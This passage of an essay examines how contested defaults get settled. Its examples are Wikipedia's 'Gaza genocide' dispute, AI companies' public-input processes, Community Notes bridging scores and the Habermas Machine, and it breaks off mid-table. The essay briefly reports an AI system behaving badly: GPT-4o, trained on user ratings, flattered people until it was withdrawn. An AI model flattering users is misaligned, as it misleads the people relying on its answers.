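In December 2023 an editor created an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Editors debated the title for two months in 2024 and changed it that July to "Gaza genocide". By late 2025 the article described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Wikipedia's own voice.

On November 2, 2025, Jimmy Wales objected to the "Gaza genocide" article on its talk page. He argued that it lacked a neutral point of view because the claim of genocide is "highly contested", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025). Gizmodo quotes him calling the article "particularly egregious".

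Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias* presented Wales's comment as a personal intervention, and some readers may have thought that Wales had overruled the editors. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the 'Gaza genocide' page?* (2025) corrected an early version that said Wales had locked the page, which was already locked when Wales commented. Wales no longer has the authority to impose a change, so the comment counted as one editor's opinion, though Wales's fame attracted reporters. According to a draft article in The Signpost, Wales gave up the special power to ban editors in 2022 and administrator rights in 2023.

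The disagreement is about whose denial counts. If reliable sources seriously dispute the claim, the neutrality policy requires attribution, and Wales was right. Israel and the United States reject the charge, as do some scholars, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled on it when Wales wrote. Supporters of the existing wording can reply that due weight depends on reliable sources, not on what governments accept. A UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had both concluded by September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide. It is harder to decide whether the experts who disagree are a significant minority or a fringe. An RfC could compare the sources, but a closer would still have to make that judgment.

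Other editors criticised Wales's comments. Forty-three organisations, including the Council on American–Islamic Relations, accused Wales and Sanger of trying to censor the article. Despite Wales's objection, the article was still titled "Gaza genocide" in 2026.

An AI company can't leave a question like this open for as long as Wikipedia can, because its chatbot has to answer whoever asks today. Wikipedia can lock a page and show readers the last version while people argue. The chatbot's answer may also repeat Wikipedia's, since chatbots get a large percentage of their information there, according to Semafor.

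### Time, exhaustion and who takes part

RfCs that ended in a formal closure took an average of 45.6 days. More than a third of that time, 16.7 days, passed between the last comment and the closure. Half of all RfCs received their first comment within about four days, but some took far longer to get one, and a few discussions lasted for years.

The discussions take up a lot of time. The average RfC had 34 comments from 12 people, which adds up to about 250,000 comments across the dataset. The largest, about a new editing tool, had 2,375 comments from 831 people. Closers told the researchers that their most complicated cases took several hours, sometimes spread over days. Some had closed such cases jointly, and four of the ten spoke well of the experience. One said a second closer had helped correct their misreading. But joint closures take even more work, so they are rare.

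People also give up. Stephen Harrison, a journalist who covers Wikipedia, wrote in February 2025 that many editors deliberately avoid articles such as those on Zionism and the Gaza war. This leaves more of the work to people with strong feelings about the conflict, who are also the most likely to fight. Rudeness probably drives others away. In one sample of 120 talk pages, editors who responded to a rude comment attacked back about half the time.

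The people who remain are unusually experienced. The median participant in an RfC had made 1,257 edits, and the median closer had made 17,556. Only 759 people closed an RfC in the seven years of the study, and 57% of them closed only one. One account closed 352, nearly 9% of all formal closures. Debates over deleting articles are similarly concentrated. More than 160,000 people have taken part in them, but 1,218 wrote over half the comments.

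Experienced editors are better at making arguments that a closer will accept, so people who know the rules have an advantage over people who know the subject. In contentious articles, the editors whose versions survive tend to cite policy more, control which references stay in, and get opponents banned more often. Someone with a sound complaint who doesn't know the procedure may therefore lose to a veteran with a weaker argument. The number of RfCs has also fallen, from about three a day before 2021 to about two a day in 2024.

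## How AI companies take public input on model behaviour

Someone who objects to a chatbot's default stance usually has to write to the company that made it. On Wikipedia, by contrast, even a newcomer can start a dispute and other editors will answer in public, though the newcomer may lose to a veteran. AI companies collect objections in several ways, and a few have asked samples of the public how models should behave.

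| Route | What goes in | Who decides | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | A thumbs up or down on one answer, sometimes with a comment | The developer, which may use ratings in training | None |
| Feedback forms | A written complaint or suggestion | Company staff | No public reply to each complaint |
| OpenAI's Model Spec repository | Nothing directly; people can read, copy and compare versions | A group of OpenAI staff from different departments | A changelog, and explanations in the Spec |
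| Revisions of Claude's constitution | Advice from experts whom Anthropic picks, and comments from earlier Claude models | Anthropic | Explanations in the constitution |
| Microsoft's consultation | Comments on a draft, over six weeks | Microsoft | A revised text, promised for late 2026 |

None of the companies describes an appeal for any of these.

### Ratings, forms and published text

A user can give a thumbs-down in a second, but it carries very little information because it doesn't show whether they found the answer biased, too long or just wrong. Even if they add a comment, they are rating one answer, not asking the company to change anything for other people.

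Users' combined ratings can still change a model's default behaviour, including in ways they didn't ask for. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company concluded that the ratings had probably weakened another part of the training that limited flattery.

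A feedback form lets people give reasons. OpenAI lists four things that usually lead to changes in its Model Spec: public feedback, problems that staff find, changes in safety policy, and new products. Only the first is open to outsiders. OpenAI credits the public with many changes, but only in general terms, so someone who filled in a form can't tell whether their feedback had any effect.

OpenAI also keeps the Model Spec in a public repository that stores each version, so anyone can see which words changed between two releases. Anyone can also copy the text and publish a rival version, because OpenAI has given up its copyright. The repository helps challengers quote the right rule. OpenAI says its staff can often reach agreement once they write the trade-offs down precisely, but outsiders can see only the resulting rule, because the discussion stays inside the company. By contrast, Messer-Kruse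 could read every argument against his edits to Wikipedia's Haymarket article.

Anthropic explains at length its reasons for the principles in Claude's constitution, so critics can challenge those reasons. The company says it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the document after reflection, and it asked earlier Claude models for comments on the draft, but users have no comparable procedure.

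### Microsoft's six weeks

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft asked the public to comment on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, its version of a model specification. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It deals mainly with human control. For example, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than seriously violate the code.

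The timing favours people who comment, because a rule is easier to change before a model has been trained to follow it. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft wasn't yet training models on the draft and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its models from 2027.

Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that Microsoft's code of conduct applies only to MAI models, the family Microsoft builds itself, and not to other models that Microsoft uses or hosts. In the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for example, the code applies to the built-in MAI model but not to the rest of the product, so a user who dislikes an answer has to find out which model wrote it to know whether the code applies. Hennis adds that Microsoft calls the code a "north star"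 and doesn't guarantee that its models already behave as the code describes.

Microsoft's six-week comment period ended on October 26. No revised text seems to have appeared by early December, so it's too early to say what the comments achieved. Even a revised text may not show whether a comment caused a particular change, or which comments Microsoft rejected. Microsoft has no duty to respond to comments, unlike US government agencies, which generally have to respond to significant public comments when they make regulations.

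### OpenAI asks a thousand people

OpenAI has published much more about how it handled public input. It first gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. Later, around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* attributes some changes in the February 2025 version to the early results.

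OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is the fullest account of how an AI company takes public input on model behaviour. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that reasonable people might want answered differently. One prompt was whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

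For each prompt, participants saw four possible answers. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, and scored a list of criteria that a good answer might meet. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, so to compare their views with its rules, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that read the Spec and used it to rank the same four answers.

People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

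The 80% figure is less impressive than it may sound, because a random ranking of four answers would match a participant's order on about half of the six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, 80% means matching just under five pairs, compared with three by chance.

The figure also measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Spec, not with the Spec itself, and OpenAI admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affects that reading. The model might have ranked the answers much as people did even without the Spec. One way to check would be to run the same model without the Spec and see how far agreement fell.

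### What changed and what didn't

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants wanting the model to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but one researcher can't read responses from millions of people.

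OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, such as those that users and developers can't override.

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a vendor's summary, reproduces one adopted change. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, but it was unclear whether this included a speech attacking a particular politician. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of an individual or a demographic group to manipulate people.

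OpenAI didn't adopt two other proposals:

- Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individual voters on a large scale.
- A large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle, but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

The refusal on tailored political content is defensible because participants who rank answers judge them as users would, while the harm from a manipulative message falls on the voter who receives it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) similarly argues that people may not fully weigh safety in a brief ranking exercise. But participants had no chance to respond to this argument. Some might have suggested a narrower rule that would let a campaign write to farmers about farm subsidies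 but not exploit a voter's private fears.

In these three cases, OpenAI adopted the change that clarified a rule it already meant to keep and rejected the request that challenged a rule. Three cases are too few to show how OpenAI treats such requests in general, and it may have adopted other changes. It published reasons for the two requests it turned down, which people who fill in a feedback form cannot expect.

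OpenAI acknowledges other limits to the study. It chose the prompts, and 1,000 people is a small sample of the world. Participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI also worries that people may not consider such a heavily automated update process legitimate.

The most important limit is that participants never approved the final wording. OpenAI concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that it could only be sure by going back to ask them. It probably could have done so, since 685 of the original participants took part in a follow-up study within five months.

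### The participants' own criteria

That follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released the criteria that participants had scored or written themselves. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). On basic income, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and they disliked answers that hinted poor people were lazy.

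Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new answers. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes:

r × n^(1/4)

Here r is the average rating and n is the number of people who gave one. Because of the fourth root, each additional rater adds less weight than the one before, so one person who feels strongly can count as much as 16 people who care moderately. For example, a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that only its author rated, at 10 (10 × 1 = 10).

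The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 who were new to the project. When shown two answers, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria capture part of what people want, but individuals disagree too much for any single score to predict their choices well.

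A shorter version of the data keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. This makes the data easier to use but can remove disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while another criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless asked. The shorter version contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

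Even in the full data, some prompts may have no responses from a small minority, because an average of 16.7 people contributed to each prompt. If a group made up 5% of participants and OpenAI assigned prompts at random, about 42% of prompts would have no one from that group. A survey like this could easily miss an answer that offends only that group's members.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Two years before OpenAI's study, Anthropic let the public write most of the rules for an experimental model. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

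About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones, to give their views on how an AI should behave. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate and unusable statements, kept those with broad support across opinion groups, and rewrote them as principles for training. Two of the excluded statements were opposites, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty first.

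The public's constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. Compared with Anthropic's, it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The two models had similar political leanings on a test based on opinion polls, so the public's greater emphasis on objectivity doesn't seem to have changed them.

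Anthropic's experiment went further than OpenAI's study, because Anthropic trained a working model on the public's principles. But it didn't release that model as a product. In March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a new constitution in January 2026, and the participants had no vote on the change.

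### Voting rules in Inclusive.AI

One of the teams OpenAI funded built Inclusive.AI, a platform on which people discuss how an AI should behave and then vote. In *From Experts to the Public*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) used it to ask 114 members of the public how a model should describe politically sensitive videos. They also interviewed ten journalists. The journalists emphasised emotion and narrative, while the public participants wanted clear facts and a neutral tone.

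The researchers compared two voting methods. In weighted ranking, people spread their voting power across the options. In quadratic voting, casting v votes for an option uses v² credits, so a person with 100 credits could cast ten votes for one option or five votes for each of four options. This lets people express strong preferences, but each extra vote for the same option uses more credits than the last.

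They also varied how much power each person had. In some groups everyone had an equal share, and in others 20% of the people held 80% of the power, so each member of that minority had 16 times as much as each person in the majority. If power is given as credits, quadratic voting reduces this advantage, because 16 times the credits provides only four times the votes on a single option.

Participants thought quadratic voting did more for political equality. This can help a company choose a method people are likely to accept, but it doesn't show whether that method produces fairer descriptions of the videos. The vote was also not binding. A developer that adopted quadratic voting would still have to stop people from opening several accounts, because someone who split 100 credits between two accounts could cast about 14 votes for one option instead of 10.

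### Grokipedia lets the AI decide

Readers can request changes to particular sentences in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. They select the text, describe the change and can add a source. Grok, the company's AI model, then accepts or rejects the suggestion and makes any edit itself.

This has advantages over Wikipedia's process. The reader doesn't have to learn Wikipedia's procedures or persuade a hostile editor. The decision also doesn't depend on finding a volunteer, whereas about a third of Wikipedia's requests for comment go stale without anyone closing them.

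But Grok also writes the articles, so it judges complaints about its own work. Any slant it picked up in training may affect both the original sentence and the decision on whether to correct it. On Wikipedia, the editors who close discussions are supposed to be uninvolved.

In December 2025 The Verge reported that Grokipedia displayed a count of about 22,000 approved edits but had no full public log of the edits or who suggested them. The Verge also found that Grok's decisions on edits to Musk's biography were inconsistent. Without a complete log, readers can't tell whether a rejection follows a consistent rule.

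The Verge's examples don't show how often Grok decides wrongly or which side benefits. An audit could adapt the mirrored tests that outsiders run on chatbots. The tester would find pairs of accurate, equally well-sourced corrections, one unwelcome to the left and one to the right, and submit them in random order from similar accounts. Two hundred suggestions on each side would be just enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 60% from one of 50%. The tester would also need to submit some suggestions twice, in different words, to find out how much Grok's decisions depend on phrasing.

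### Being consulted and being able to contest

In a consultation, the company chooses the question, the participants and the dates. People outside the company can contest a default only if they can raise the question themselves and whoever decides has to answer it.

The woman whose 400 test speeches showed a model arguing better for legalising assisted dying than against it could not submit that evidence with a thumbs-down. OpenAI's survey would have helped her only if the company had recruited her and included assisted dying among its prompts, and even then it would have asked her about four prepared answers, not her own tests. Microsoft would have accepted her evidence between September 14 and October 26, but its draft concerned only MAI models. On Wikipedia she could open a request for comment at any time, and her opponents would have to address her figures or risk losing the dispute.

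A company that relied only on formal challenges would hear mostly from people with the time and skill to bring them. Wikipedia's requests for comment, for example, mostly attract experienced editors who know how the procedure works. Consultation can include people without that time or skill. OpenAI's survey reached people in 19 countries, who didn't need to know that a Model Spec existed to take part. It could also reveal widely shared complaints that nobody had organised to make.

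But surveys are poor at finding faults that the company hasn't thought to ask about, and they don't oblige it to defend a rule against a good argument. For this reason, Cohen and Suzor want outside groups to be able to challenge decisions. The woman with the 400 speeches can still attach them to a feedback form, but the company doesn't have to reply.

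## Votes that reward agreement across opposing camps

If an AI company let outsiders propose new default answers, it would still need a way to choose between the proposals. In a majority vote, the larger camp wins whenever people vote along party lines. The count also depends on who chooses to vote. Early in Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checking program, contributors tended to rate notes written from the opposing side, so a note's total partly reflected how many opponents had noticed it.

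At first, Twitter (now X) recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Even with a threshold that high, a camp that supplied nine-tenths of the raters could get a note recommended without anyone else's support. Twitter replaced this rule with bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Anthropic used a simple form of the same idea to choose statements for the public's constitution.

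### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate them helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Only notes with a high enough score appear to everyone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model behind the score:

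r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here r̂ is the predicted rating that rater u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The global mean, μ, reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept, i_u, reflects how lenient this rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they're on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

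Nobody tells the program what a rater's politics are. It looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and people who rate the same notes alike end up close together on the scale. While fitting the model, it also adds a penalty for large values:

0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The program penalizes the intercepts five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and credits the note only with the rest.

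As an invented example, suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty belong to one camp (f_u = 1) and 20 to the other (f_u = −1). All have average leniency (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.2.

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, everyone | Note factor f_n | Note intercept i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the model's equations are 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 for the larger camp and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1 for the smaller one, so the intercept i_n is 0.30 and f_n is 0.40. A majority vote would pick note A, but X shows notes with an intercept of at least 0.40, so only note B would appear.

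This calculation leaves out the penalty, which holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out its effect as

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the intercept the note would approach if similar ratings kept coming in. Note B's r̄ is 0.45, so with 100 ratings it scores 0.41 and appears. With 20 ratings it would score 0.31 and stay hidden, and it needs 72 to reach 0.40.

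### Later changes and notes written by AI

The 0.40 threshold was still in force in 2026, but X has added other conditions. A note's viewpoint factor must now lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Laprevotte, and its status locks two weeks after it is written. Since late 2025 a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. X also holds every note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if another model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. The code and the ratings are public, so an outsider who doubts a decision can rerun the scoring.

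The biggest change is that AI now writes many of the notes. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. It drafts notes with versions of the Grok model, one of them trained on what raters had previously found helpful. It also deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, which helps explain why its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI, and 30% had no AI-proposed notes.

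Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours and has built an AI note writer, objects in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so X has less control over the notes than over Grokipedia.

### What the notes achieve

In a December 2021 survey, Twitter compared bridging with its old 84% rule. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the old rule's notes, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful. Twitter used this survey to pick the algorithm, so the 41% may overstate the effect. In a second survey the effect was 26%, but that survey included notes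 that scored too low to appear on the site.

The notes also seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. Accuracy may be lower on subjects where raters have less solid evidence to check.

Notes reduce sharing too. When Twitter showed notes to a random selection of users, those users were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than users who didn't see the notes. Two later studies found that a note cut reposts by 46% and the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But Laprevotte reports that only 9% of notes are shown, on average 26 hours after the post. By the time a note appears, a post has typically had about 80% of its engagement, which limits how much the program can reduce the spread of misinformation.

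Notes can stay hidden because raters disagree or because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met every condition except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many of these notes had stopped getting ratings after a day, so waiting longer wouldn't have helped. Laprevotte suggests publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which raters found about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had chosen.

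Bridging works worst on polarising posts, where a correction may matter most. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analysed 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and data on political divisions in 13 countries. The Community Notes algorithm correctly found the main political divide in these countries. But because it requires agreement across that divide, it shows too few notes on polarising posts. Notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were less likely to appear than other notes.

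During the Los Angeles mayoral race in June 2026, for example, a rumour spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a newly released batch. The claim was false, and anyone could check it. DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote about fifty notes correcting it, but none appeared because the raters couldn't agree.

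### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes selects from texts that people or AI models have already written. Another approach is to have an AI write a text that both sides can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Botvinick and Summerfield, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built for this purpose at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and equal discussion can produce agreement.

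Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a social or political question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then showed the group the statement that did best in this simulated vote. Members criticised it, and the AI revised it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people, mostly in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided after the process, but people who only read one another's opinions did not. The AI's margin was modest, and the human mediators were participants without professional training.

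Critics doubt that this counts as deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Members of these groups never talked to one another, so they could approve a text without understanding the people they disagreed with. This lack of understanding matters less for a chatbot's default answer, since the company mainly needs a text that both sides consider fair.

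A more important limitation is that the system was trained to win approval and doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group believes the same false claim, the statement may well repeat it. A vague statement can also win approval because it gives nobody anything to reject. A developer using the method would therefore need to have people compare the agreed text with more specific answers, and to check the facts separately.

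### A trial on chatbot answers

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested cross-camp approval on chatbot answers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, using Stray's standard of maximum equal approval rather than the Community Notes formula. They chose 20 US issues on which people's values conflict, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 prompts from Reddit posts. Some prompts were neutral and others were emotionally charged.

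Each prompt received eight answers. Five were default answers from different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side and a "balanced" one. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs. The researchers asked each of 7,434 Americans for their position on four of the issues, then had them rate one answer on each. The scores below are averages over the 20 issues, on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

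| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

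On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind did so on more than 15%. Approval of Grok's default answer was almost as even between the two sides as approval of the balanced answer, but both sides liked it less, which a test only for left or right slant would have missed.

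On average, people's approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers that agreed with them, on each side. The drop was larger on some topics. Conservatives' approval of answers about abortion fell by 26%, and liberals' approval of answers about moving police funding to social services fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute this to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. One participant, shown a balanced answer on school vouchers, replied that there were not two sides to the question.

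These results are better evidence about formats than about particular answers. The study collected 29,736 evaluations of 1,600 answers, or about 19 per answer, split between people on the two sides. That's too few to pick the best wording for a single prompt. A score of 0.68 also falls just short of "agree" on the rating scale, so the balanced answer was acceptable to most people but not popular. Still, the study shows that people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same answer about it.

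### How a company could choose a default this way

The woman who found that a model writes better arguments for legalising assisted dying than against it could submit an alternative to the current default answer. Her opponents could submit theirs, and an AI mediator could draft another from both sides' written opinions. People with opposing views would then rate all the answers without knowing who wrote them.

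The Community Notes formula could count the votes, since it works for more than notes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied it to statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had voted on, with "agree" in place of "helpful". But the formula needs many votes from each person to infer their viewpoint, and Birdwatch required at least ten ratings from each rater. For a vote on one subject, it would be easier to ask people their viewpoint, as Stray and colleagues did.

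The company couldn't copy X's threshold, because X can show no note, while a chatbot has to give some kind of answer. If the current answer stayed in place whenever no alternative reached the threshold, it would have a large advantage on the subjects where people disagree most. It would be fairer to include the current answer among the candidates and adopt whichever does best across the camps.

A vote on one answer also wouldn't settle how the model should respond to other wordings of the question, so people would need to vote on rules. For example, the company could have a model write 20 answers under each proposed rule and ask both camps to rate the answers. The ratings would show which rule produces answers that both sides accept, and raters wouldn't have to read the model specification.

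### Approval is not truth

A bridging vote measures whether people on both sides approve of a text. An accurate answer can fail, as the notes about the Los Angeles votes did, and a false one can pass if both camps believe it. If a large camp thought that vaccines cause autism, the answer with the best cross-camp score would probably reject that claim less clearly than the evidence justifies.

Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out purely factual disputes. They suggest that having to satisfy opponents might encourage accuracy, since each side would object to the other's false claims, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, a developer should check the factual claims in every candidate before the vote and use bridging only for disputes about values and names, which still requires someone to decide which disputes those are.

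### Which camps count

X's program places everyone on a single line. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second dimension in the pilot, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. One dimension may be enough for notes on political posts in general but still miss the divide on a particular subject. When Stray and colleagues compared people's positions across their 20 issues, opinions on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with the usual split between liberals and conservatives. On assisted dying, a vote that balanced Democrats against Republicans could miss the important divide, which might be between religious and secular people, or between disabled people who fear pressure to die and patients who want the choice.

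A small group's votes can have little effect on the score even when the main camps are the right ones. Suppose 97 of 100 raters come from two large camps, and 80% of each camp find a text helpful. The other three belong to a small community that the text misdescribes, and all three reject it. With μ at 0.2 again, their votes lower the score only from about 0.55 to 0.53, still far above the threshold. The company could count the community as a separate camp and require its approval, but then three people could block any answer. It would probably be better to let them object separately and have someone assess their reasons, because a text can be factually wrong even if only three people notice.

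### Raters who coordinate

Blocking a text under bridging is easier than getting one approved, because approval needs support from both sides. In the earlier example, note B scored 0.41 with 100 ratings. If nothing else changed, three more "not helpful" ratings would push it below the 0.40 threshold. Real attacks usually need more people, since few notes score so close to the threshold. In simulations by Truong, Wu and colleagues, a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted.

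Some people have already tried to sway these votes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that had posted the claim asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other.

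Raters can also pretend to be moderate by approving some of the other side's notes, so that their votes later count as agreement across the divide. X looks for groups of accounts that rate together, and it judges raters partly by how often their ratings match the final result. That second check can discourage honest dissent, because someone who is right about an unpopular note loses standing. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes estimating each rater's quality as part of the model, so that unreliable raters have less influence.

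An AI company could make it hard for organised groups to get their members onto the voting panel by inviting a random sample of people instead of letting anyone join. But the company would again be choosing who takes part, so outsiders would need a way to check how it drew the sample.

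## Turning a decision into a changed model

When a request for comment on Wikipedia ends in a consensus, someone edits the article and the next reader sees the new wording. An AI company that accepts a challenge can't edit the model's answer in the same way, because the model writes a new answer each time. The company has to change something that shapes the answers, then check whether they changed as intended.

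### Four ways to change a stance

Editing the system prompt is the fastest way to change a model's answers. A developer might add a line such as "On assisted dying, give each side's best arguments", and every conversation that starts afterwards will include it. But the line affects only the products that use that prompt. xAI sells businesses a version of its Grok model called "Unprompted Grok", which runs without the instructions the company gives the public bot on X. The New York Times put the same political questions to both, and the business version gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

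A developer can also change which pages the model retrieves by blocking a site, ranking it lower or sending the model to an official source. This should help if the slant comes from those pages, as when chatbots cited partisan sites posing as local newspapers. It won't change answers the model writes without searching.

After a company rewrites its model specification, staff still have to train a model to follow the new rule or put the rule in a prompt before the model's answers change. But the new rule changes what the company will treat as a mistake from then on.

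Retraining changes the model itself. The developer writes new example answers or changes which answers earn a reward, and the new behaviour appears in every product built on the retrained model. Retraining takes longest and can alter answers that nobody complained about. A developer that has kept an earlier model can go back to it, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o began to flatter people in April 2025, but it also loses the newer model's improvements.

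The times below are rough estimates, except for Wikipedia's.

| Change | Speed | Who gets it | What outsiders can see | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edit | Seconds | Every reader of the article | Old and new text, editor, time | Revert the edit |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Users of products with that prompt | Nothing, unless the company publishes the prompt | Restore the old prompt |
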